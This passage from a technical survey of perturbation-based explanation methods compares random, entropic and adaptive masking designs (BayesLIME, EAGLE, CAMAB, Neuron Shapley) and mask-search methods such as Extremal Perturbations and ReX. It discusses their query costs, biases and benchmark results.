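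| Entropic | 400 | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| Random | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 |
| Entropic | 4,000 or 8,000 | 17.8 | 18.2 |
| Random | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 |

With 50 queries, random masks beat leave-one-out by 2.7 points if the experimenter averages the answers, but lose to it by 6.5 points if the experimenter uses regression. Regression has to fit 49 scores and a constant, so 50 queries leave no spare answers to average out the interactions. With 400 queries, regression does better than averaging. Going from 400 random masks to 4,000 or 8,000 adds less than three points.

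With 400 or more queries, random masks beat entropic ones by 5 to 14 points, depending on the calculation. Even with 8,000 queries, every entropic mask hides at most three regions or keeps at most three. These masks never test what happens when about half of the picture is visible, although the quality score depends on this. The result does not measure how accurately each design estimates Shapley values. Pihlgren and Främling's version of the SHAP calculation also multiplies both sides of the regression by the full Shapley weight instead of its square root, and does not weight the constant, so it would not return exact Shapley values even with every possible mask.

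In Pihlgren and Främling's figures, the choice between random and entropic masks made the largest difference. They also replaced the square grid with regions that follow colours and edges, and used soft-edged masks to give neighbouring pixels different scores. Together these two changes added about three to five points. The formula for the scores mattered less, and with the largest random samples all the formulas were within two points of one another. This is why the paper's title emphasizes segmentation and smoothing.

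The newest of the three classifiers dates from 2015. In *D-CRISP*, Andres and Del Ser studied YOLOv8, a more recent network that locates objects in photographs. They compared D-RISE, a version of RISE for such networks that masks the cells of a 16-by-16 grid, with two methods that mask regions following the image's contents. These two methods divide the image at five scales, from 50 to 800 regions. With 5,000 masks, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.228 for D-RISE and 0.118 and 0.139 for the other two. With 500 masks, the region-based methods scored 0.137 and 0.146, still better than D-RISE with 5,000.

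All three methods choose at random which cells or regions to hide, so this is evidence about segmentation rather than planned masks. It suggests that segmentation can matter more than it did in Pihlgren and Främling's tests, perhaps because objects vary so much in size that no single grid suits them all. Regions that follow the image's content can also mislead. In one photograph, YOLOv8 detected a person reflected in a mirror. The region-based methods tended to highlight the whole mirror, although the person took up less than about 30% of it. D-RISE mainly highlighted the person's head.

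## Choosing each mask from earlier answers

Adaptive methods use the answers to earlier queries to avoid further queries on parts whose role is already clear. Some query the mask whose answer they can predict least well. Others test the set of parts that currently looks best, and others keep testing only the parts whose rank is still uncertain.

### Querying where the fit is uncertain

BayesLIME is a version of LIME that puts an error bar on every score. Dylan Slack and colleagues introduced it in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020). It replaces LIME's regression with a Bayesian one, which starts from a prior belief that every score is near zero and revises this belief after each answer. The mean of the revised belief provides the scores. Their uncertainty is proportional to the matrix

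$$V = \Big(I + \sum_n \pi(z^{(n)})\, z^{(n)} z^{(n)\top}\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\pi$ is LIME's locality weight, which is largest for masks close to the original input. For a new mask $z$, the variance of the predicted answer is proportional to $1 + z^\top V z$. BayesLIME's focused sampling draws a large pool of random masks, queries those with a high predicted variance, refits the regression and repeats. In a talk about the method, Slack (2022) listed faster convergence and better stability as its benefits.

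Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, object that this rule ignores how far a candidate is from the original input. The experimenter may pay for a query and then give its answer almost no weight in the regression. Their own method, EAGLE, calculates how much each candidate would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about the scores. The reduction is $\tfrac12\log(1+\pi(z)\,z^\top V z)$, so the best candidate is the one with the largest value of

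$$\pi(z)\, z^\top V z.$$

An example with three parts shows how the rule works. Let every mask have a locality weight of 1, and let $V$ start as the identity matrix. If the first mask is $(1,1,0)$, which hides the third part, then

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & -1/3 & 0\\ -1/3 & 2/3 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Repeating this mask would score 0.67. Keeping only the third part, $(0,0,1)$, scores 1 because no query has tested that part yet. The mask $(1,0,1)$ scores 1.67 because the regression also cannot yet predict the separate effect of the first part. The masks $(0,1,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$ score the same. If the experimenter chooses $(1,0,1)$ and updates $V$, the score of $(0,1,1)$ falls to 1.5, that of $(1,1,1)$ falls to 1, and no other mask scores above 0.63. The third query therefore uses $(0,1,1)$, so the first three masks keep each possible pair of parts once.

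These calculations do not use the model's answers. Chugh and colleagues prove that, for a linear surrogate with Gaussian noise, the update of $V$ depends only on the masks. An experimenter could therefore draw the candidate pools in advance, choose all the masks and run all the queries at once. EAGLE is in effect a fixed design that the experimenter calculates one mask at a time. BayesLIME's ranking of candidates does not depend on the answers either. Its predicted variance includes a factor that depends on them, but this factor is the same for every candidate.

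Realistic locality weights can make the rule repeat a query. Before the first query, $z^\top V z$ is just the number of visible parts, so both factors favor masks that hide very little. If the weights in the three-part example follow LIME's formula, with the kernel width of $0.75\sqrt d$ that Chugh and colleagues use, the original input has the highest score after $(1,1,0)$ is queried, and it still does after it has been queried itself. Querying it again is useless if the model is deterministic, but the surrogate treats everything that a linear function cannot explain as fresh noise, which repetition would average out.

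Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, use a more flexible surrogate, a Gaussian process, which can fit curved functions and gives a standard deviation $\sigma_n(x)$ for its prediction at any input $x$. Their method, UnRAvEL, chooses the input that maximizes

$$-\left\lVert x - x_0 - \frac{\bar\sigma\epsilon}{\log n}\right\rVert + \sigma_n(x),$$

where $x_0$ is the original input, $\bar\sigma$ is the average spread of the features and $\epsilon$ is a random draw from a normal distribution. The first term rewards closeness to a randomly shifted copy of the original, and the second rewards uncertainty. The shift shrinks as the number of queries $n$ grows, so later queries crowd around the original input. Saini and Prasad count this as an advantage, because it indicates when to stop. Chugh and colleagues call it a source of bias. It also wastes queries, because nearly identical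 inputs reveal little about what each part does. As with the linear surrogate, the formula for $\sigma_n$ contains no answers from the model. They affect the choice only if the experimenter uses them to re-estimate the settings of the Gaussian process along the way.

### Stable scores and accurate scores

Chugh and colleagues tested these methods on four tabular and two image datasets. They gave each method 500 queries per explanation, repeated the explanations, and used Jaccard similarity to measure how far the top five parts agreed. Jaccard similarity is the number of parts that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The table also includes GLIME, which draws its perturbed inputs close to the original instead of weighting them by distance, and Tilia, which fits a small decision tree instead of a linear function.

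| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult Income | Magic | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| BayesLIME | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.617 | 0.765 | 0.755 |
| UnRAvEL | 0.501 | 0.332 | 0.276 | 0.427 | 0.148 | 0.099 |
| GLIME | 0.635 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.624 | 0.519 | 0.920 |
| Tilia | 0.834 | 0.721 | 0.783 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.734 |
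| EAGLE | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.861 | 0.825 |

EAGLE was the most stable method on four of the six datasets and came second on the other two. BayesLIME was more stable than LIME on only three, by at most 0.05, which only weakly supports the benefit Slack claimed. UnRAvEL was the least stable on the images. Chugh and colleagues divided each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into 20 regions. UnRAvEL's similarity there was 0.148, slightly below the average of 0.155 expected for two random choices of five regions. Saini and Prasad had found UnRAvEL more stable than LIME. Since Prasad took part in both studies, the contradiction probably comes from different settings, and it is a reason not to rely on either ranking.

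Chugh and colleagues also report D-efficiency, which measures how much the volume of uncertainty described by $V$ has shrunk. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to match BayesLIME's D-efficiency after 500, which is 22% to 38% fewer. But EAGLE picks each mask to shrink this same volume. With the masks held fixed, D-efficiency would also be the same for a model that returned random numbers, because $V$ does not depend on the model's outputs. The same applies to A-efficiency and cumulative information gain, two related measures that they plot.

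EAGLE's savings were larger on a combined measure of how rarely the scores change sign between runs and how similar their rankings are. With 60 to 240 queries, it matched the result BayesLIME reached with 500. This measure also tests stability, and Chugh and colleagues do not report any test of faithfulness, such as predicting the model's output on unseen masks, so their results do not show that EAGLE's scores are more accurate. A prior contains no information about the model, but a strong one can make scores repeatable by pulling them all towards zero. When Chugh and colleagues strengthened the prior to about ten times the default, consistency improved.

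EAGLE's mask distribution may also explain part of the gain in stability. The rule favors masks that hide little, and in a model with interactions this changes the average effect that the regression estimates. Balance alone should matter much less, because with 50 regions and 500 queries, a perfectly balanced design would lower the variance of each score by only about 10% compared with coin-toss masks. Chugh and colleagues' theory does not establish an advantage over random masks. Their limit on the total information gained holds for every sequence of masks, because the proof never uses the selection rule.

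Selecting masks takes time as well. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, 500 queries took 0.11 seconds with LIME, 8.2 with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 102 with UnRAvEL. The model was a random forest, which runs quickly, so LIME could have used tens of thousands of random masks in the time EAGLE needed for 500. Selection could be worthwhile for a large language model, where each query takes far longer than selecting a mask.

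### Thompson sampling

CAMAB, by contrast, does use the model's answers to choose masks. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, designed it to find the sentences that support a language model's response, the same task as ContextCite's. The multi-armed bandit in the title is a gambler's problem: which of several slot machines to play when their average payouts are unknown. Thompson sampling solves it by drawing a plausible set of payouts from the gambler's current beliefs and playing the machine that would be best if the draw were true. CAMAB applies this idea to sets of sentences:

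1. Start from the belief that each sentence's effect is about zero, with a variance of 1.
2. Draw one list of effects at random from the current belief.
3. Keep every sentence whose drawn effect is positive and hide the rest.
4. Query the model and record the average log-probability per token of the original response.
5. Update the belief by Bayesian linear regression, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out. The final mean effects are the scores.

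CAMAB's first mask hides each sentence independently with probability one half, since each drawn effect is as likely to be positive as negative. Once a sentence's estimated effect is two standard deviations above zero, CAMAB hides it in only about 2% of the queries. The estimated effects of irrelevant sentences stay near zero, so it continues to hide those sentences about half the time. Two sentences that both look important almost always appear together, so later queries provide little evidence about which of them matters more.

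This happens because Thompson sampling is designed to collect high rewards. The response is most probable when every helpful sentence is visible, so the algorithm moves towards showing all of them. Measuring each sentence's effect is a different goal that requires hiding helpful sentences too.

Pan and colleagues compared CAMAB with KernelSHAP and ContextCite on questions that require several facts (HotpotQA), news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) and questions about Wikipedia pages (TyDi QA). They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, let the model write a new response and measured its similarity to the original response with BERTScore. A lower BERTScore means that the removed sentences mattered more. Each cell gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B after 20, 40 and 60 queries.

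| Dataset and sentences removed | CAMAB | KernelSHAP | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 1 | 0.525 / 0.509 / 0.511 | 0.668 / 0.562 / 0.527 | 0.605 / 0.601 / 0.598 |
| HotpotQA, 3 | 0.464 / 0.421 / 0.418 | 0.598 / 0.471 / 0.444 | 0.549 / 0.537 / 0.529 |
| HotpotQA, 5 | 0.445 / 0.407 / 0.402 | 0.562 / 0.453 / 0.423 | 0.527 / 0.496 / 0.499 |
| CNN/DailyMail, 1 | 0.642 / 0.613 / 0.614 | 0.648 / 0.617 / 0.613 | 0.671 / 0.668 / 0.670 |
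| CNN/DailyMail, 3 | 0.526 / 0.485 / 0.480 | 0.532 / 0.483 / 0.478 | 0.544 / 0.535 / 0.532 |
| CNN/DailyMail, 5 | 0.452 / 0.405 / 0.406 | 0.455 / 0.406 / 0.399 | 0.479 / 0.459 / 0.454 |
| TyDi QA, 1 | 0.479 / 0.473 / 0.470 | 0.542 / 0.488 / 0.476 | 0.542 / 0.539 / 0.536 |
| TyDi QA, 3 | 0.392 / 0.378 / 0.381 | 0.455 / 0.400 / 0.379 | 0.474 / 0.468 / 0.458 |
| TyDi QA, 5 | 0.371 / 0.345 / 0.343 | 0.420 / 0.368 / 0.353 | 0.452 / 0.442 / 0.440 |

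CAMAB clearly leads on both question-answering datasets at 20 queries, and its results there at 40 queries are slightly better than KernelSHAP's at 60. On the news summaries, the two methods are nearly equal throughout, though KernelSHAP is slightly ahead in all three rows at 60 queries. Pan and colleagues suggest that news articles are an easy case because their key information is concentrated in predictable places.

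They also ran HotpotQA with 100 queries and measured how far the log-probability of the original response fell, where a larger fall is better. CAMAB did not improve with the extra queries. Removing its top five sentences lowered the log-probability by 0.733 at 60 queries and 0.730 at 100, while KernelSHAP's result rose from 0.710 to 0.747. KernelSHAP also overtook CAMAB when they removed three sentences, though CAMAB was still slightly ahead on BERTScore. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can settle on a suboptimal solution, and that KernelSHAP and ContextCite may give better attributions when many queries are available.

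Another test compared the scores with the sentences that human annotators had marked as supporting the answer. With 40 queries on 200 HotpotQA questions, CAMAB's top sentence was a marked one in 78% of cases, against 68% for KernelSHAP and 5.5% for random scores. The gap between CAMAB and KernelSHAP is 20 questions, probably too large to be due to chance. The test measures agreement with people, which is not quite the same as faithfulness to the model.

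### The missing control for CAMAB

These comparisons do not show that the adaptive choice of masks caused the improvement, because the methods also scored the response differently. ContextCite fits the log-odds of the response, whereas CAMAB and KernelSHAP used the average log-probability per token. This difference may matter a good deal. With 40 queries on Llama, KernelSHAP beat ContextCite on all three datasets, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found that ContextCite did better than a version of it with KernelSHAP's weights, especially with few masks.

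KernelSHAP received the same kind of answer as CAMAB but processed it differently. CAMAB's regression starts from a prior, so it gives sensible scores even when there are fewer queries than sentences. KernelSHAP's masks keep half the sentences on average. In Pan and colleagues' timing test on HotpotQA they kept 16.8, so these texts probably had about 34 sentences. Twenty answers cannot determine 34 effects without a further assumption. CAMAB's lead at 20 queries, where it is largest, could therefore come mainly from the regression.

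The fairest control would fit CAMAB's own regression to masks chosen by coin toss, with the same prior, the same kind of answer and the same number of queries. If the result matched CAMAB's, Thompson sampling would have contributed nothing. Pan and colleagues do not report this control in the main paper or the appendices. Their "Random" baseline assigns random scores to the sentences without querying the model, so comparing against it shows only that the other methods do better than guessing.

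Pan and colleagues also suggest that the regression's uncertainty matrix captures interactions between sentences. In one example with 11 sentences and 200 queries, the strongest correlations were between sentences on the same topic, though the one they cite was only 0.18. But the formula for this matrix, like that for $V$, contains only the masks, so a correlation between two estimated effects shows how well the masks separated the two sentences. The model's answers influence it only through CAMAB's choice of masks.

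### Sampling only what is still unsettled

If a user wants only the most important parts, the experimenter can stop testing a part once it is clear whether that part is among them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used this principle in Anchors in 2018. An anchor is a small group of parts that preserves the model's prediction with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, when the other parts are replaced at random. The method starts with single parts, keeps those that preserve the prediction most often, and extends them one part at a time until a group reaches the chosen probability.

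The adaptive step chooses which candidates to sample using a confidence interval for how often each one preserves the prediction. In every round, it samples the weakest-looking of the current leaders and the strongest-looking of the rest, because these two are the most likely to be in the wrong group. It stops when their intervals overlap by no more than a small tolerance.

This takes far fewer queries than measuring every candidate precisely. Estimating a probability to within two percentage points can take about 2,400 queries, or 48,000 for 20 candidates. If the best candidate preserves the prediction 95% of the time and another does so only 60% of the time, about 30 queries are enough to rule out the second. In general, the number of queries needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. Large differences therefore take few queries to detect, and when few parts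 matter, most parts are far below the cutoff.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) apply the same reasoning to the Shapley values of filters, the pattern detectors inside an image classifier. They remove a filter by fixing its output at its average value. Removing all the filters one at a time in random order gives one sample of each filter's effect on the classifier's accuracy.

To find the top 100 filters, they calculate a confidence interval for each filter after every round. They continue to sample a filter only if the 100th-largest estimate lies inside its interval by more than a set tolerance. With $t$ samples whose variance is $\hat\sigma^2$, half the width of the interval is

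$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t-1)},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error and $R$ is the range of possible effects. The second term keeps the interval wide while there are few samples, when the variance may look small by luck.

On SqueezeNet, a classifier with 2,976 filters, this rule needed on average 8.7% of the samples that ordinary sampling took to estimate every value to within the same tolerance. It saves samples on the many filters clearly outside the top 100 and the few clearly inside. Filters close to the cutoff need as many samples as with ordinary sampling. The resulting values were still close to those from full sampling, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

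The saving depends on the tolerance. Ghorbani and Zou set it at 0.0001, and with $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$ the second term alone falls to that level only after about 86,000 samples per filter. Ordinary sampling had to reach this precision for every filter, including clearly unimportant ones. With a looser tolerance, ordinary sampling would need fewer samples and the saving would be smaller.

They equate the saving in samples with an equal saving in model runs, which may overstate the saving in runs. In a full pass through the filters, the output after one removal is also the starting point for the next, so each effect takes about one run, whereas an effect measured in isolation takes two. The saving in runs could therefore be as low as a factor of six. They save roughly another factor of ten on both networks they tested by counting the remaining effects as zero, without measuring them, once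 so many filters are missing that accuracy has collapsed.

The top-ranked filters were important. In Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, removing the top ten lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, reuse the rule to decide which filters to freeze when a network learns a new task. The rule stops sampling a filter once it is clearly at the top or the bottom, although they describe it as giving more samples to filters with high estimated values. They also use the standard interval, $z_\alpha\hat\sigma/\sqrt t$, without the extra term for small samples. If a filter's first few effects happen to be almost identical, its interval is very narrow and the method may stop sampling it too early.

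### What adaptive sampling costs

When earlier results decide how often the experimenter samples a part, the plain average of that part's results can be biased. Suppose that a part's effect is $+1$ in half of all contexts and $-1$ in the other half, so its true average is zero. The experimenter takes one sample and drops the part if the result is negative. If it is positive, they take a second sample and average the two. The final score is $-1$ half the time, $+1$ a quarter of the time, and 0 a quarter of the time, so the expected score is $-0.25$. The bias is downward because the experimenter takes a second sample only after a positive result, so a negative first result is never corrected.

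With Neuron Shapley's rule, this can happen on both sides of the cutoff. The rule may stop sampling a filter because its estimate is too low or too high, so the scores tend to exaggerate the differences between filters. The high rank correlation suggests that the effect was small on SqueezeNet, where even the adaptive rule took thousands of samples for most filters, but it could be much larger with a budget of 40 queries.

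A Bayesian regression such as CAMAB's avoids this problem if its assumptions hold, because the belief after each answer is correct no matter how the experimenter chose the mask. The regression assumes, among other things, that the effects add up. If the parts interact, the choice of masks determines the contexts in which CAMAB measures each effect, and these contexts shift as the queries proceed. The final score then mixes effects from different contexts, and it is hard to say what quantity it estimates.

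Chance results from the first few masks can also have a lasting effect on the scores. In the earlier example where either of two sentences answers the question, coin-toss masks give each an average effect of 1/2. If the first few masks favor sentence A, CAMAB starts to keep A visible almost all the time. Hiding sentence B then makes no difference, so B's score drifts towards zero and CAMAB is unlikely to test B without A. In another run, B might score higher instead. Each run would report only one decisive sentence, although there are two.

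Adaptive queries also can't all run in parallel. In the timing test with 100 queries, CAMAB took 33.9 seconds per explanation and KernelSHAP took 36.9. CAMAB was faster partly because its masks left shorter texts. But KernelSHAP's queries take about 0.37 seconds each and could all finish in under a second if the provider ran them in parallel, while CAMAB would still take over half a minute. Ghorbani and Zou used 100 machines, each working on a different random order, and needed a central process to keep sending them updated estimates and intervals. EAGLE's experiments ran 10 initial queries and then 49 batches of 10, but the answers never influenced the choice of masks, so they gave up running all the queries in parallel for no benefit.

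Adaptive methods also lose most of the benefit of reusing one set of masks for several outputs. For a response with 20 statements, an adaptive method that uses 40 queries per statement needs 800 queries, whereas ContextCite can use the same 32 for all the statements. The adaptive method's stored answers would also be poorly suited to studying interactions, since they come mostly from similar masks.

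### Keeping some queries random

The simplest remedy is to reserve a fixed share of the queries for random masks, in which a coin toss decides whether each sentence is hidden. If a quarter of 60 queries are reserved, each sentence is hidden in about seven of the 15 random masks, whatever the adaptive rule selects. A sentence whose early results were misleading by chance is therefore tested again. The experimenter can also leave these 15 masks out of the fit and use them to test how well the scores predict the model's output, though 15 answers give only a rough measure.

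Reweighting can remove the bias if the experimenter knows how likely each mask was. Let $q(z)$ be the probability of mask $z$ under coin tosses, and $p_t(z)$ its probability under the adaptive method at step $t$. Then

$$\hat a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{q(z^{(t)})}{p_t(z^{(t)})}\left(4z_i^{(t)}-2\right)v(z^{(t)})$$

is an unbiased estimate of part $i$'s average effect over coin-toss contexts, provided that every mask always has some chance of selection. Masks that the method favors count for less, and masks that it rarely picks count for more. If the method makes a coin-toss draw with probability 1/4 at every step, no weight can exceed 4, which keeps the variance under control.

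Reweighting is less useful for rules that always pick the highest-scoring mask. Such a rule gives its chosen mask a probability near one, while coin tosses would almost never produce that mask, so its weight is close to zero. The targeted queries then add almost nothing to the estimate, which relies on the reserved random masks. Thompson sampling spreads its choices more widely, but the drawn effects are correlated, and it is difficult to calculate the exact probability of a mask with dozens of sentences.

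Methods that stop sampling when an interval clears a cutoff need intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter checks them. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned sample size. If the experimenter recalculates it after every sample, the chance of missing at least once is much higher and approaches 100% as sampling continues. The interval that Ghorbani and Zou use has the same limitation, although its conservative second term leaves a wide margin in practice.

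One correction divides the allowed error among all the checks. If the interval after $n$ samples may miss with probability $\alpha/(n(n+1))$, the probabilities add up to $\alpha$ over an unlimited number of checks. For effects with range $B$, half the width of the interval becomes

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2n(n+1)/\alpha\big)}{2n}}.$$

After 100 samples and with $\alpha=0.05$, this is $0.25B$, compared with $0.14B$ for the corresponding interval at a single planned check. Matching the narrower interval would take about four times as many samples. More refined versions widen the interval less, but any version that lets the experimenter stop at any time widens it somewhat. With many parts, the experimenter also has to divide $\alpha$ by their number.

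These intervals guarantee the ranking, but the averages are still biased. If the user also needs accurate sizes, the experimenter can split the budget, as with Lasso. The adaptive stage chooses the top few parts, and fresh random masks then measure only those. The plain averages of the new answers are unbiased.

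## Searching for the most influential mask

A mask search looks for a single mask with an extreme effect, usually one that hides the smallest necessary set of parts or one that keeps only the smallest sufficient set. Both are optimisation problems, which need a formula that scores each mask (the objective) and an algorithm that finds a mask with a good score without trying them all.

### Gradient descent on a mask

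Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, call the first problem the deletion game and the second the preservation game. Their method, Meaningful Perturbation, lets each mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that a pixel can be partly blurred. In the deletion game, it minimises

$$\lambda_1\sum_i (1-z_i) + v(z),$$

where $v(z)$ is the probability of the class and $\lambda_1$ is a price for each hidden cell of the mask. In the preservation game, it minimises $\lambda_1\sum_i z_i - v(z)$.

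Because the mask values are continuous, a backward pass through the network can calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each value. The search then works as follows:

1. Start by blurring a circle in the centre of the photograph. Use the smallest circle that achieves 99% of the drop in score caused by blurring everything.
2. Run the model on the masked photograph and calculate the gradient.
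3. Move every mask value a small step in the direction that improves the objective.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a total of 300 rounds.

For the image classifier GoogLeNet, the mask has 28 by 28 cells. Leave-one-out would need 785 queries to measure the effect of every cell, whereas one forward and one backward pass give the effect of a tiny change in each. However, the backward pass requires access to the model's weights, and the effect of a tiny change can be uninformative. If a cell matters only after its neighbours have been removed, its gradient in the full picture is close to zero. Starting the search with a large blurred circle partly avoids this problem.

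Fong and Vedaldi also penalise differences between neighbouring cells and randomly shift the photograph by up to three pixels in every round. *Explaining by Removing* calls such additions key to visually compelling explanations. Without them, the search tends to find masks that exploit quirks of the network.

### Fixing the size of the mask

The result depends on $\lambda_1$, the penalty for each hidden cell. At Fong and Vedaldi's setting of 0.0001, and ignoring the smoothness penalty, hiding another cell improves the objective if it lowers the class probability by more than 0.0001. A higher $\lambda_1$ gives a smaller mask, and nothing in the photograph determines the right value. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the model's output, the mask's area and its smoothness have no common unit, so masks found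 with different settings are hard to compare.

Their method, Extremal Perturbations, fixes the visible share of the image, $a$, and looks for the best smooth mask of that size:

$$z_a = \arg\max_{\sum_i z_i = a d} v(z).$$

To enforce the size, the algorithm sorts the mask values and heavily penalises any difference from a list in which a share $a$ of the values are ones and the rest are zeros. This penalty also pushes the values towards 0 or 1. To make the mask smooth, the algorithm spreads each high value to its neighbours by taking a soft maximum, which leaves the peaks nearly unchanged, whereas blurring would lower them.

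Fong and colleagues repeat this for six mask sizes between 5% and 80% of the image, and report the smallest mask that scores at least as high as the whole image. Each size takes 1,600 gradient steps, so a full explanation takes 9,600 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. In one example, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. The rest may have contained evidence against the class, or the blurred image may have been unusual in a way that raised the score.

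They argue that a single extremal mask is informative about a whole family of masks, because no smaller mask does as well. This is true of the exact optimum among smooth masks, but gradient descent can stop at a worse mask. With only six mask sizes tested, the true minimum size could also lie anywhere between two of them.

### Adding one region at a time

Greedy selection needs no gradients. The experimenter starts with every region hidden, tries revealing each one in turn, keeps the one that raises the objective most, and repeats this with the remaining regions. For an image divided into 64 regions, revealing them all this way means testing $64+63+\dots+1=2{,}080$ masks. The order in which the regions were revealed ranks all of them.

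A classical result guarantees that the greedy set scores at least 63% as high as the best set of the same size, provided that the objective is submodular and never falls when a region is added. Submodular means that a region adds less when more of the others are already visible. *Less is More* (2024) combines four scores for each set of regions into a submodular objective, and reports better insertion and deletion results than earlier methods on two face datasets and one bird dataset. A later paper with the same main title, *Less is More* (2025), keeps the greedy rule but doesn't require its objective to have either property, so the guarantee no longer applies.

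Greedy selection can miss regions that raise the output only when combined. Suppose region A alone gives an output of 0.6, while B and C give 1 together and 0 separately. The best pair is B and C, but the greedy method picks A first. Adding B or C then makes no difference, so the method ends with a pair that gives 0.6.

### Splitting the image and refining the parts that matter

ReX, short for Causal Responsibility eXplanations, also works without gradients. It asks which combinations of parts are enough for the original classification. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) gives the procedure:

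1. Cut the image at random into four parts.
2. Query the model on the 14 combinations that keep at least one part and hide at least one.
3. Give each part a responsibility according to the combinations that preserve the classification.
4. Cut the parts that contributed into four again, and repeat the test on the smaller pieces.
5. Start again from a different random partition, several times, and merge the results into one map.
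6. Add pixels in order of responsibility until the model returns the original class.

In *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that suffices by itself has a responsibility of 1, and a part that needs at least four others to suffice has 1/5. For example, if the first quarter of a photograph suffices alone, the second and third suffice only together, and the fourth never helps, their responsibilities are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

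The random partitions matter because a single partition can cut through an important feature and produces only a crude map. An earlier version of the method, in *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021), merged several partitions for this reason.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) puts the number of queries on the order of $2^s nN$, where $s=4$ is the number of parts in each cut, $n$ the number of pixels and $N$ the number of initial partitions. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, $2^s n$ is about 800,000. This is a worst case, since ReX doesn't refine parts that contribute nothing. If only one part in each cut needed refining, reaching single pixels would take eight rounds of 14 queries, or 112 per partition.

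ReX aims for a minimal sufficient set, which stops being sufficient if any pixel is removed. A minimal set need not be the smallest one. In the review "Dreadful, not recommended", the words "not recommended" are a minimal sufficient set, although "dreadful" is a smaller one.

| Method | Needs gradients | Cost in the sources | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful Perturbation | Yes | 300 gradient steps | One soft mask |
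| Extremal Perturbations | Yes | 1,600 gradient steps for each size | One nearly binary mask for each size |
| Greedy selection | No | 2,080 masks to rank 64 regions | A ranking of regions, or the first few |
| ReX | No | 14 queries per cut, over several partitions | A responsibility map and a sufficient set |

### A comparison with equal budgets

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) provides the best controlled comparison of search with other methods. The study used six text-classification datasets and allowed each method 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. All the main results are for BERT, a Transformer, with ten models trained normally on each dataset and ten trained partly on masked texts. The study also checked the results on two datasets with RoBERTa, another Transformer.

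An explanation was a set of words to keep when measuring sufficiency, or to hide when measuring comprehensiveness. The set could make up 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the text, and the final score was the average over these four sizes.

The simplest search, random search, draws 1,000 sets of the right size and returns the best. Hase and colleagues' own method, parallel local search, makes ten separate runs of 100 queries each. Each run starts from a random set and repeatedly swaps a chosen word for an unchosen one, keeping each swap only if it improves the objective. A run never tests the same set twice.

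The table gives results for normally trained models, in percentage points of class probability. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better. A negative sufficiency means the model assigned the class a higher probability when given only the selected words than when given the full text.

| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME / random search / local search | Comprehensiveness: LIME / random search / local search |
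|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.0 / −1.5 / −1.7 | 82.2 / 87.4 / 88.0 |
| BoolQ | 2.2 / −0.6 / −1.2 | 52.0 / 55.8 / 72.8 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.1 / −17.1 / −20.8 | 47.6 / 42.8 / 56.3 |
| FEVER | −0.2 / −1.5 / −2.0 | 33.9 / 32.5 / 37.7 |
| MultiRC | −5.2 / −7.4 / −10.2 | 39.8 / 35.3 / 40.0 |
| SST-2 | 2.0 / −0.9 / −0.9 | 52.4 / 56.1 / 56.3 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. It led the second-best method by up to 17 points in comprehensiveness (on BoolQ) and 5.4 points in sufficiency (on Evidence Inference, with the models trained on masked texts). The SST-2 texts were so short that Hase and colleagues could test every possible set, and both random and local search came within 0.2 points of the best score. On RoBERTa, local search beat LIME and random search on both measures and both datasets.

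A gradient-based search for discrete masks, adapted from Fong and Vedaldi's method, did worse than random search in all 20 comparisons on the five datasets with longer texts. Each step used two passes instead of one, and the search was set to look for sets of 5% of the words, whatever size was required. It might do better if tuned for each size.

The query budgets were equal for a single explanation but not for the scores averaged over four sizes. A search has to start again for each size, so it used 4,000 queries in total, while LIME ranked the words once, with 996 queries, and cut the ranking at four places. In a second test, Hase and colleagues gave the searches only 250 queries per size. Search methods then did significantly better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons, and LIME did better in eight, seven of them on comprehensiveness. Local search beat random search seven times and lost once.

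Local search performs poorly with small budgets because each of its ten runs has only 25 queries, too few to replace many of the words in its random starting set. On FEVER, where documents average about 280 words, local search scored 25.8 on comprehensiveness, compared with 29.1 for random search and 33.9 for LIME.

### Keeping the best mask or averaging over all of them

Random search and random masking can use the same queries. Random search keeps only the best mask, while random masking averages the model's outputs over all the masks to score each part of the input.

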